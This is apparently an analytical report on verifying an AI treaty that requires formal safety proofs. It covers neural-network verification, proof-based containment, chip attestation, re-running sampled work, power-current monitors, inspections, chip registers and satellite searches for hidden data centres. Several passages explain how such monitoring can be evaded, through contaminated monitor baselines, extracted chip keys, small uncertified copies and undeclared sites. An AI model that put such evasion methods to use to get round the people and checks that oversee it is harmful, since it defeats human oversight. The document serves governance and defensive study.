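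A treaty body would also have to deal with updates to certified systems. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes agents that search for a faster version of an existing program together with a proof that the two are equivalent. An operator could use the same method to change a certified controller without certifying it from scratch, by proving that the new version behaves like the old one. The equivalence proof would have to cover timing if the old proof relied on it, and any mistake in the old specification would carry over to the new version.

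ARIA is now testing these methods on software that people already depend on. Its programme page lists £22 million for eight projects, with aims that range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes the call for a later round, which offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. Teams must state their threat models and assumptions, and they work in eight-week cycles. After each cycle, an independent group attacks what they have built. A successful attack on proved software would reveal a missing assumption or a gap in the specification. A treaty body could use the same arrangement to estimate w and s, though no results from the eight projects were public when ARIA announced them.

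### What tools can prove about neural networks

Proofs about neural networks are much less advanced. A network with one input, x, between 0 and 1, shows why. One unit outputs the larger of 2x − 1 and 0. Another outputs x unchanged, and the network subtracts the first unit's output from the second's. Can the result be negative?

Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so a rough calculation puts the result between −1 and 1, which does not settle whether it can be negative. To settle that, we can split the problem at x = 0.5, where the first unit switches on. Below 0.5 the result is x, and above 0.5 it is x − (2x − 1), or 1 − x. Neither is ever negative, so the proof is complete. The proof needed two cases for one switching unit, and a network with 40 such units could need about a trillion.

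Verification tools avoid most of these cases by showing that many units cannot switch for any of the inputs being checked. This works best when the inputs vary little, so the tools typically prove local properties. For example, they may prove that the network gives a photograph the same label if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Such a proof covers only that photograph and its near copies.

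Researchers compare such tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams worked on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the next round, which again compared tools by speed and by the size of problem they could handle. One of the largest networks in the competition's history is VGG-16, an image classifier from the 2022 round with about 138 million weights. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B has more than 800 times as many. Size is only part of the difficulty, because a small change to a question is also harder to define than a small change to a photograph.

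A method better suited to a neural network that runs a machine produces what Ammann's thesis calls a neural certificate. The certificate assigns every state of the reactor a number that is never negative and is at least 1 in every disaster. A proof then shows that, according to the world model, from any state the number's average value one step later is no higher than its current value. If the reactor starts in a state whose number is one in a million, its chance of ever reaching a disaster is at most one in a million, because a higher chance would by itself push the average above its starting value.

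An AI can search for a suitable set of numbers, and the checker only has to confirm that they meet these conditions, without following every possible future. The "average" is the world model's average, so w is as large as before. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, including one at the University of Birmingham on certificates of this type and another on faster verification of neural networks.

### Whether a general-purpose model can carry a proof

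A chatbot has no equivalent of the reactor's pressure limit. Critics of a proof requirement for such models object that nobody can state a useful property of a system that answers any question, or prove one if it were stated. Dalrymple and colleagues consider getting around the first problem by requiring that the model never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Checking this would take a reliable method of reading beliefs out of a network, which is difficult while the network remains a black box. Such a model has no p to put into the bound. Supporters of a proof requirement have three main replies.

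Some researchers would prove properties of the software around the model. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that engineers can define safety for a whole self-driving car without being able to define what it means for its camera software to recognise objects correctly. For a language model, the surrounding software could provably keep it from opening a network connection or copying its own weights. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest managing a computing centre under a specification that includes legal limits on computing power, which would suit a treaty. The property is easy to state, and the proof would cover the software that allocates chips, regardless of the model's internal reasoning.

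Containment does much less to prevent harm from the model's permitted output. A perfectly contained chatbot still sends text to its users, and that text may help one of them make a poison. ARIA originally planned to offer AI through restricted interfaces, each with quantitative guarantees for a particular use, as a safer alternative to general chat. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine British teams were to develop such guarantees. ARIA later cancelled the next phase, explaining that rapid progress had falsified its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A restricted interface protects people less when an unrestricted one is easily available.

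Tegmark and Omohundro also propose that a system prove each action safe before taking it. The checker looks only at the proposed action, so nobody needs to understand the network. This suits actions that engineers can describe exactly, such as opening a valve. But the risks of separate actions add up. If a system takes a million actions a day, each with a proved risk of at most one in a billion, the proofs only limit the yearly risk to about 36%. Delay can also be dangerous. If a grid controller cannot find a proof within two seconds, refusing to act may cause the blackout, so it needs a backup whose actions in the meantime have already been proved safe. Answering a question is also an action, and its consequences depend on the person who reads the answer.

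The most radical reply is to replace the network with ordinary code. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that the main advantage of neural networks is in learning, so once training has found a good method, conventional software could carry it out just as well. Either the AI would write the program itself, or another AI would study the trained network and extract its methods. They concede that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might have to be as capable as the systems people want to control, so the technique could arrive too late.

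After a successful conversion, developers would still have to write the specification. They could prove that the new code never crashes or leaks a password, which would be useful, but they would need a formal definition of harmful advice before they could prove that it never gives any.

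## Checking that the proved system is the one that runs

A safety certificate describes one program, but the state that submitted it may be running another. The r in the reactor's sum of risks stood for the chance of this, and no proof can lower it. Someone has to check the machines, which belong to the state under suspicion. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

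*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes those tools in detail. Mauricio Baker of RAND, an American research organisation, and four co-authors reviewed the literature and adapted a framework used by the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also interviewed 18 specialists, in fields from hardware to international relations, asking them to point out errors or answer narrow technical questions. The team judged more than 20 methods on effectiveness, false alarms, secrecy, security, speed and cost, then grouped the better ones into six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own: features built into chips, taps on network cables, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The study is a working paper without formal peer review, and many of the technologies it assesses did not yet exist.

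Baker's team divides the job into four tasks: checking that a state describes its computing accurately, that the work it describes complies with the rules, that its declared sites do no other large-scale work, and that it has no hidden sites, which is a separate problem. A proof requirement makes it simpler to judge whether the described work complies, because a proof checker can replace many tests on a rival's model. It doesn't help with the other three tasks, and a cheating state would choose the check that is easiest to evade. If inspectors would catch 95% of false descriptions but only 20% of undeclared work, the state would describe its official work honestly and do the prohibited work without declaring it, with a 20% chance of being caught.

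### Fingerprints and attestation

Linking a certificate to a program starts with a fingerprint, or hash, a short string of digits computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the whole fingerprint, and for the standard methods nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. If the certificate contains the certified program's fingerprint, B can recognise that program without keeping a copy.

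The parties have to decide which files to fingerprint. Engineers often prove properties of source code, but a chip runs machine code, which a compiler produces from the source. If A and B each compile the source and get identical files, neither has altered the program during compilation, though both still rely on the compiler. A neural network's weights and settings also need fingerprints, as do any monitor and backup that the proof covers.

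A fingerprint identifies a file but cannot show that a chip has loaded it. Attestation is meant to show that, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and vouches for a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. When the chip starts, a small fixed program takes the fingerprint of the next piece of software before loading it, and that piece does the same for the one after.
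3. B sends the chip a new random number, so that A cannot reuse yesterday's answer.
4. The chip signs a message containing the random number and the fingerprints.
5. B checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the certificate.

A valid answer shows that something holding the key reported the certified program at that moment. B must trust that the key never left the chip, that the chip took the fingerprints accurately and that nobody changed the software afterwards. B also needs to know about jobs that A would rather not report. Baker's team proposes using secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. If A cannot replace that software, the software can sign a record of every job. Open-source code for a limited version of these records already exists, but matching a record to a model is harder if the operator has disguised the weights.

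Chip makers including Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced a related feature, Confidential Computing. The parties send encrypted data that only an agreed program on a particular chip can unlock, and the chip signs the result. In a pilot, the UK AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic, an AI company, and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools. Under a proof requirement, the agreed program could be B's proof checker. A could then submit a proof that refers to secret weights, and B would learn only whether the checker accepted it.

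*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attestation needs more research before governments could rely on it for AI chips. Training a leading model uses hundreds or thousands of chips at once, but the paper cites earlier work by Petrie and colleagues, who found that Nvidia's version of attestation did not then support jobs spread over several chips. The company had suggested adding this in its next generation.

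### Chips that refuse to run uncertified software

A chip could also refuse to run anything that lacks a certificate, as Tegmark and Omohundro want "provably compliant hardware" to do. The parties could check each proof once, on their own computers, and then sign a list of fingerprints of approved programs. The chip would only have to check that a program's fingerprint is on the list before running it. This is simpler than building a proof checker into every chip, but it makes whoever signs the list very powerful.

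Another version uses licences that expire. Baker's team describes chips that slow down unless they periodically receive a signed confirmation that their recent work was compliant. Such chips would be of little use for violations even in a building that inspectors had never found. The parties would still have to locate the chip factories to make sure new chips have the lock, and track down older chips that don't.

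B might want to issue the licences, but it could then shut down A's data centres during a crisis by withholding them. Baker's team suggests that A could issue them from a small set of its own chips, while B monitors all communication with those chips. B would see every licence but could not withhold one, so A could license a forbidden program, but B would find out. A would keep spare licence-issuing chips in secure storage in case of sabotage.

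Tamper-proofing is the hard part, because a chip that blocks forbidden work must keep blocking it while its owner has it in a laboratory, with plenty of time and money to break the protection. A chip that shows signs of tampering without preventing it is useful only if an inspector later examines it.

### Re-running a sample of the work

B can check what a data centre did by repeating some of it. *If you can't trust then verify* explains one proposal for models that answer outside requests. Every answer leaves the building through an optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light in two. B's computer receives one of the beams and sends home only a fingerprint of the answer. A can compute the same fingerprint to confirm that B is sending nothing else.

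A keeps the original requests. Later B picks some of the fingerprints, and A must deliver the corresponding requests and the model's weights to a sealed room in the data centre. A computer from each side repeats the calculation there, and only a signed verdict leaves the room. If A had answered with N but delivered M for the check, the new fingerprint would not match the old one.

This directly tests whether the certified model produced an answer. A must commit to each answer before it knows which ones B will check. A few hundred random checks a day can expose small amounts of cheating, for reasons nuclear inspectors worked out long ago. B must trust that its computer received every answer, and A must trust that B's computer in the sealed room will never leak the weights.

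Exactly repeating a computation is hard because computers round numbers. In the standard double-precision format, adding 0.1 to 0.2 and then adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 to 0.3 and then adding 0.1 gives 0.6. AI chips may add numbers in a different order depending on which requests they process together, and the tiny differences that result occasionally change the model's next word. The parties can standardise the order, which may slow the chips down, or tolerate small differences, which leaves some room for cheating.

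Training is also harder to repeat. The model may be saved only at long intervals, and repeating the training between two saves could occupy the whole data centre. This matters less for a proof requirement than for a limit on training, because a proof requirement applies mainly to systems in use.

### Cables and power

Re-running work checks only the answers that B knows about. To find other work, B can monitor everything that enters and leaves the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on each link to the outside world to fingerprint all the traffic. The device also rewrites unused parts of the data packets and evens out their timing, so that neither can carry a hidden message. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

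The design aims to stop an uncertified system's results from leaving the building unnoticed through the monitored links. It does not directly stop A from running such a system inside. This is enough for a model that has to send orders to a power grid, but it is weaker for a system whose result is small, such as a password, because a person can memorize it and walk out.

B can use a chip's power use to check what it is running. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson trained the detection software only on permitted work, namely a small language model handling requests and the chip standing idle. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training hidden in five different ways. In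 a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

According to Kimpson, two other experiments in 2026 instead trained their software on examples of forbidden work. They reached 97% and 98% accuracy overall but did much worse on some disguises the software had not seen, and in one case detection fell to 43%. Training the monitor only on permitted work avoids that problem, but the result then depends on an honest recording of that work. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms that everybody notices. If the operator contaminates the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors can test the monitor by running some training themselves. In one of Kimpson's failed set-ups, the monitor flagged only 0.17%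 of such training, against 100% for a working monitor, but monitors affected by other kinds of contamination passed this test.

Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, and did not test the detector against an operator who adapted to it. The forbidden work in the test was training. If A swapped M for an uncertified model of the same design, the chips would still be answering requests, so there is less reason to expect their power use to reveal the swap. Re-running is a better way to check for that kind of swap.

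### Inspectors and seals

Inspectors can't see a computation, but they can count chips, compare serial numbers, trace cables and look for any that bypass the taps. They can put tamper-evident seals on servers and check later whether anyone has opened them. An intact seal shows that the server has stayed closed, provided A cannot copy the seal or get in another way. Inspectors can also take apart a random sample of the monitoring devices. In nuclear arms control, the host's representatives accompany the inspectors throughout, and Baker's team proposes the same for AI.

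*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that many ideal technical checks are not yet feasible, but that inspections of data centres can often replace them. Article VII of MIRI's draft treaty takes this approach, with continuous on-site checks of total chip use at declared sites. The methods may include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, features on the chips, declarations of the work done, and re-running that work at an international facility. The agency may also restrict the links between chips to make training easier to tell apart from answering requests. If these methods can't give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods confirm that they stay off.

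That last rule works for a halt, where idle chips are acceptable. Under a proof requirement, A would be running systems it had already proved safe, perhaps in a hospital or a power grid. It would be very unlikely to agree to switch them off because a sensor was unreliable.

### One month at a declared data centre

Suppose all these methods work, and A declares a data centre with 10,000 chips that runs the certified model M with its monitor and backup. Numbers without a named source are invented for illustration.

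On day 1, B's inspectors count the chips, seal the servers and confirm that every fibre leaving the building passes through a splitter. They supervise a recording of the chips' power use while M answers requests. Then they run some training themselves to check that the monitor raises an alarm.

From day 2, the chips send an attestation every hour, and B picks 300 answers a day to re-run, all of which match. The power monitors cause more trouble because they raise false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours on one chip, and at that rate 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but even at a thousandth of that rate, B would have 27 alarms a day to explain. B could look only for alarms that many chips raise together, or use the alarms to decide which work to re-run.

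On day 9, one rack raises alarms for four hours. A explains that engineers were testing replacement parts. For ambiguous findings, Baker's team suggests first requesting clarification, then conducting a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks, and finally imposing a temporary pause or partial penalties. B asks to re-run the test, and A agrees.

On day 14, A's engineers find a security hole in the monitor program and repair it within an hour. The repaired program has a new fingerprint that no certificate covers. If A installs it, every chip will report an unapproved program, but the hole stays open if A waits for a new proof. A could switch to the certified backup in the meantime, or prove that the repaired monitor behaves like the old one except when somebody tries to exploit the hole. A treaty that did not provide for such repairs would cause a technical breach every few weeks.

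On day 21, A replaces 40 failed chips. Inspectors watch the replacement, reseal the servers and record where the old chips go, because a chip that leaves one building as scrap could reappear in another.

On day 30, B adds up the chips' time. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. M's declared work accounts for 6.8 million, and the sensors show the chips idle for another 300,000. The remaining 100,000 chip-hours, or 1.4%, may be measurement error. But a model like gpt-oss-120B needs only one chip, so A could have run 139 copies of it all month within that margin of error. Adding up chip time works well for detecting a large training run, but a proof requirement forbids even one uncertified copy. Baker's team acknowledges that physical sensors would probably miss small-scale use.

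### When one side designed the chip

Attestation depends on trusting whoever made the chip, and rival states may not agree on whom to trust. Suppose a company in state A designed the chips in A's data centre and created their secret keys. The company could then make a device that signs whatever A wants, so an attestation from these chips gives state B little more assurance than A's own word, unless B can verify their design.

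If A's data centre uses chips designed in B, then B can trust the signatures, but A has to run its most sensitive work on a rival's hardware, which might contain a backdoor for spying or remote shutdown. Fear of such backdoors is one reason states might refuse a proof requirement. The United States and China would face both situations at once if each checked the other.

A chip from a maker that both sides trust could still have flaws. Baker's team reports that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security module in Intel chips that had a high security certification. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

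The parties could disclose the chip design and compare it with scans of finished chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of techniques for checking chip design and manufacture, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. They propose avoiding any processor that both sides must trust. B's computer takes the fingerprints, and A watches every signal that B's computer sends out. When the parties need random numbers that neither can predict, they generate them jointly with a cryptographic coin toss. In the sealed room, each side repeats the calculation on its own machine, so a faulty or rigged chip would make the results differ.

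This removes the need to trust a chip, but the parties must trust the building instead, because one unnoticed cable or radio transmitter would defeat the taps. Cankaya and colleagues leave the physical monitoring of the site to others. Inspectors would have to find the cable, and they are much better equipped for that than for finding a flaw buried in a chip. Taps, re-running and inspections look like a better foundation than attestation for rivals who make their own chips, though attestation could still give an early warning of honest mistakes.

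### How ready the methods are

Baker's team concludes that states could eventually build all six layers, but that the layers based on chips, taps and sensors could probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest because they need no new technology. They are less suited to a proof requirement, since a few people can start an uncertified copy of a model without their colleagues noticing. Harack and colleagues describe one route to verifiable rules on data-centre computing. It would need purpose-built checking hardware in each data centre, and a separate data centre, verified by all parties, for confidential calculations.

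Prototypes began to appear in 2026. Amodo, which hosted the chip for Kimpson's experiment, is building a pilot that re-runs work on a rack of H200 chips with network taps. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo's account from the summer gives no results for either project. Kimpson's measurements, which cover one method on one chip, are therefore among the few public results.

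*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a standard for such prototypes. To be confident that checks on a site that claims only to answer requests would substantially slow secret training, its author wants at least one of three things: proof that accounts for more than 95% of the computation, erasure of the chips' memory every few minutes, or re-running strict enough to leave less than 0.01% of the output's capacity for hidden messages. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds. The thresholds are one person's judgement and concern training, but a prototype's builders could at least measure their results against them.

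Shih and colleagues sort the ways of checking claims about AI into approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, but their abstract does not define these terms. Audits and inspections would seem to belong to oversight, and taps, sensors and attesting chips to infrastructure. "Proof-based" could refer to cryptographic evidence that a computation took place, to formal proof that a program is safe, or to both. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing discusses both in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, writing that mathematical proof can sometimes settle whether code does what its makers claim, and that cryptography can show an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights. A treaty that used the word "proof" would have to specify which kind.

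### Small controllers

Most of this research is about very large computing sites. Baker's team covers computing jobs that use thousands of chips for months. The systems most likely to have formal proofs, such as the reactor controller, may run on a single industrial computer that would never appear in a count of AI chips.

In some ways a small controller is easier to check. It does the same job every day and doesn't need the fastest chip, so its designers can add a separate chip only for security. Several of the experts Baker's team interviewed recommended dedicating part of a chip to security. One said it is very difficult to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. An inspector could also, in an afternoon, copy the controller's program from its memory, compute the fingerprint and compare it with the certificate.

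The number of sites makes inspection difficult. If a country has 5,000 listed plants and a team of inspectors can visit two a day, 250 days a year, one team would need ten years to visit them all. Ten teams could visit each plant once a year. Even then, an operator who replaced the program the day after a visit could run the replacement for most of a year before the next one, unless a seal or an attestation revealed the change.

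## Finding undeclared systems that carry no proof

Suppose state A runs only certified programs at its declared sites and passes all of state B's checks there. A also runs an uncertified model on 200 chips in an undeclared building that it owns. A is violating the proof requirement, and B could check the declared sites for years without finding out.

### The completeness problem

Checking that A has declared every covered system is much harder for B than checking that a declared one complies. For a declared system, A hands over a certificate and lets B confirm that it matches the running program. To show that there are no undeclared systems, B would have to rule out every place where one could be. Finding one undeclared building would prove a violation, but B could search a thousand innocent ones and still not know whether A was complying. Formal proof does not help, because A will not submit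 a certificate for a system it is hiding.

Designers of checks for declared sites sometimes leave the search for undeclared ones to others. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of one such scheme, treats unknown data centres as out of scope. It describes them as a "very important, upstream problem" whose solutions are more political than technical.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, has an appendix on a hypothetical treaty with a rule similar to a proof requirement. The treaty would allow frontier AI development only if an international body has approved a safety case, a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors could eventually check whether a developer follows its approved case, but inspectors would also have to make sure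 that nobody else develops AI without one. Accounting for the chips could be enough if development takes a great deal of computing power and the chips are under control. Otherwise, inspectors would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and Scher and Thiergart are unsure how well these would work.

Scher and Thiergart set a high standard for checks because they assume states may spend billions to defeat them. They want checks to make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. At $30,000 each, 5,000 chips cost $150 million, which such a state could easily afford, though it would have more trouble buying them unnoticed.

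### Chip production and sales records

If B knows how many AI chips the factories have made and where most of them are, it only has to look for the missing ones. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a group of 5,000. Searching data centres would also waste effort, because most contain no AI chips, and some run secret government networks that no state would want to open to inspectors.

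In a chip register, owners report which chips they hold and where, and update the entry after every sale. Inspectors visit the sites and look for a random sample of the listed chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set up a register in less than a year. New chips are easier to track, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. If the register includes every new chip, B has to search only for chips that A acquired before the treaty.

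There are many of those older chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these and leave around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had identified the facilities for only 15% of the chips. A million missing chips would be a serious gap for any AI treaty, but especially for a proof requirement, because a single chip can run an uncertified copy of a model like gpt-oss-120B.

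Chips could also help to establish their own location. A server sends a chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. Like attestation, this fails if A extracts the chip's secret key. Scher and Thiergart think a secure version is at least two years away. Engineers could add one to existing chips only after finding them.

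Missing chips also become more useful with time. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then after three years 5,000 hidden chips could do work that would have needed 135,000 at the start. This assumes that A's secret project keeps up with the best methods, which would be harder if the treaty also restricted AI research.

### Power, heat and satellite images

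AI chips turn electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is often visible from above. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains what analysts look for. Cooling towers appear as clusters of large circular fans, and backup generators as regular rows of thin rectangles near the main hall. A building of similar size with only lorries around it is more likely to be a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a similar approach, which combines images with documents such as building permits to find a site's exact address and then follows its construction.

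Satellite images are useful for checking an owner's claims about a known site. FAS compared images with company announcements for a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, and found inconsistencies. But the images do not show chips, and the study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller data centres may be in ordinary buildings with no clear outward signs.

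Koopmanschap and Barten work out how these signs fade as a site shrinks. They measure size by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power:

| Size in H100 chips | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Others with a similar power demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines and several hundred data centres |
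| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between roughly 1,300 and 30,000 data centres, among others |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Millions of medium-sized businesses |

The largest site in the table stands out because its chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have a cooling tower. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. One researcher's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit is based on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

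Satellite images are cheap compared with what a cheating state might spend. FAS gives commercial prices that start at about $15 per square kilometre. At that price, photographing all 9.6 million square kilometres of China once would cost around $144 million. Spending more on images would not help find a site that looks like the buildings around it.

All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. If A is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. B would also need the utility's help to get electricity records, and the utility may answer to the government that B suspects. A site with its own generators may not appear in those records. Even in the United States, where researchers can consult permits and local news, Epoch AI expects to miss some sites. It told 404 Media,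 in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together provide significant computing power.

### Intelligence, whistleblowers and embedded auditors

People can reveal undeclared systems that equipment cannot detect. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), national intelligence agencies voluntarily give international inspectors tips about possible secret nuclear facilities, which the inspectors then investigate. These tips matter because inspections of declared sites alone can miss secret programmes, as they did with Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before 1991. For AI, IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies improve how they collect and analyse intelligence on foreign AI development. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that third parties have difficulty checking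 one state's intelligence. A state may know that a building is suspicious but be unable to convince others without exposing its source.

Whistleblowers are most useful against projects with many participants. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden system has a 0.5% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it within a year is 63% if 200 people know and 2.5% if five know. A would also choose the five for their loyalty, which could lower the chance further. Interviews have a similar weakness, since their value depends on how well the participants can lie.

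MIRI's draft treaty tries to give inspectors more people to talk to. Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify, and Article IX sets out how to check compliance. In the version on the website for If Anyone Builds It, each state assigns a domestic agency to keep in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish those who break the rules. The agency also sets up a secure way for researchers to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident. The international agency may interview researchers and monitor the jobs and whereabouts of those who used to work on restricted topics. It may also place auditors permanently in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

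AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that digital monitoring, together with on-site inspectors who can question staff and examine hardware, would make unapproved training extremely hard to hide. It compares this to taking off from a runway without an air-traffic controller noticing, but the comparison holds only for sites that are monitored. An auditor at a declared laboratory might notice that chips, money or senior engineers had gone somewhere else, but would not see the place they had gone to.

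Monitoring specialists is a better way to enforce a ban on building frontier models than to enforce a proof requirement. The annotations to Article IX cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge amount of computing power. If the number of people who can do this is close to that, inspectors could track them, though Scher and Thiergart warn that this raises privacy and sovereignty problems. Running a finished model does not take this expertise, so a state could break a proof requirement without employing any of these specialists.

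Some of these ideas appear in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which lists 28 promising mechanisms and groups those aimed at covert projects separately. It ranks the mechanisms in each group by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. Nobody has measured how often any of them would find a hidden AI system.

### Detection against time

Without measurements, B has to assume a rate of discovery. If all its methods together have a 30% chance of finding a hidden project in any one year, the chance that the project is still hidden after t years is 0.7ᵗ. The chance that B has found it is therefore 1 − 0.7ᵗ, which is 16% after six months and 66% after three years.

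What matters is whether B finds the project before breakout, when A obtains the forbidden capability. The times in this table are illustrative:

| What A does in secret | Time to breakout | Chance that B finds out first |
|---|---|---|
| Starts an uncertified copy of a model it already has | One day | 0.1% |
| Trains a model like gpt-oss-120B on 5,000 hidden chips | One month | 3% |
| Prepares a building for chips it already has, then trains | Six months | 16% |
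| Acquires chips secretly, builds a site, then trains | Three years | 66% |

The second row is generous to B. If 16 chips perform 10²² operations in a week, 5,000 chips running at the same speed per chip would need only about 11 days for the 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The month allows for slower running and interruptions.

Better detection would not be enough for B in the first two rows. To have an even chance of discovering the one-month project in time, B would need methods that find 99.98% of hidden projects within a year. B would do better to look for the slow preparations, such as the purchase of chips, because it has little time left once A has the chips and the building.

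The 66% may also be too high, because it assumes that every hidden project is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half of them have a 60% chance of discovery each year and the other half are so well hidden that B never finds them. The average in the first year is still 30%. After three years, B has found 94% of the first kind and none of the second, or 47% overall. The projects still hidden after the early years are mostly the ones that B cannot find, so another year without a discovery should reassure B less than the first did.

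### A hidden site, a secret workload and a downloaded model

A secret data centre with 10,000 chips produces the most evidence for B to find. Its construction takes time, its cooling equipment may be visible, and electricians, builders and operators know it exists. The chip register might still not reveal it. Suppose A declares 1.1 million chips, and B estimates from sales records that A has 1.12 million, give or take 5%. B's margin of error is 56,000 chips, more than five times the number in the hidden site. B could conclude from the register that a site of this size is possible, but would need satellites or informants to find it.

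A secret workload at a declared data centre is in a place that B can inspect, but it may take up very little of the machines' time. Some of the best tools for policing a limit on training don't help here. Scher and Thiergart favour limits on the data links between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could be closely connected to each other but have only a slow link to the outside, which could carry text but not the data that groups must exchange in large-scale training. The groups could then answer requests but not efficiently train a large model together. A proof requirement, however, forbids answering requests with an uncertified model, which these chips could still do. Chips designed only for running models don't help either, for the same reason.

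B could instead try to control which models enter the building. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a dangerous model's weights within a few secure sites as a way to monitor every copy. Under a proof requirement, B would also have to keep uncertified weights from coming in, perhaps on a pocket-sized disk. This is particularly difficult at sites that do secret government work, because A could have a legitimate reason to keep B's inspectors out of a room and also be running an uncertified model in it. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for such work, and Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities.

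B would find almost no sign of an open-weight model running on ordinary hardware. A personal laptop can run a small one without drawing unusual power, and the laptop would not appear in a chip register because these usually cover specialised AI chips. Even if B found a copy running in A's capital, it might not know whether a ministry or a student had started it. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice an attempt to pool a large number of consumer chips. That helps B detect covert training, but not a small model that runs on a single laptop.

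A treaty could have A promise to prohibit the use of uncertified copies, prosecute serious cases and report on its enforcement, rather than promise that no uncertified copy runs anywhere in its territory. This promise is weaker, but A could keep it, and B could check it by reading A's laws and following the court cases.

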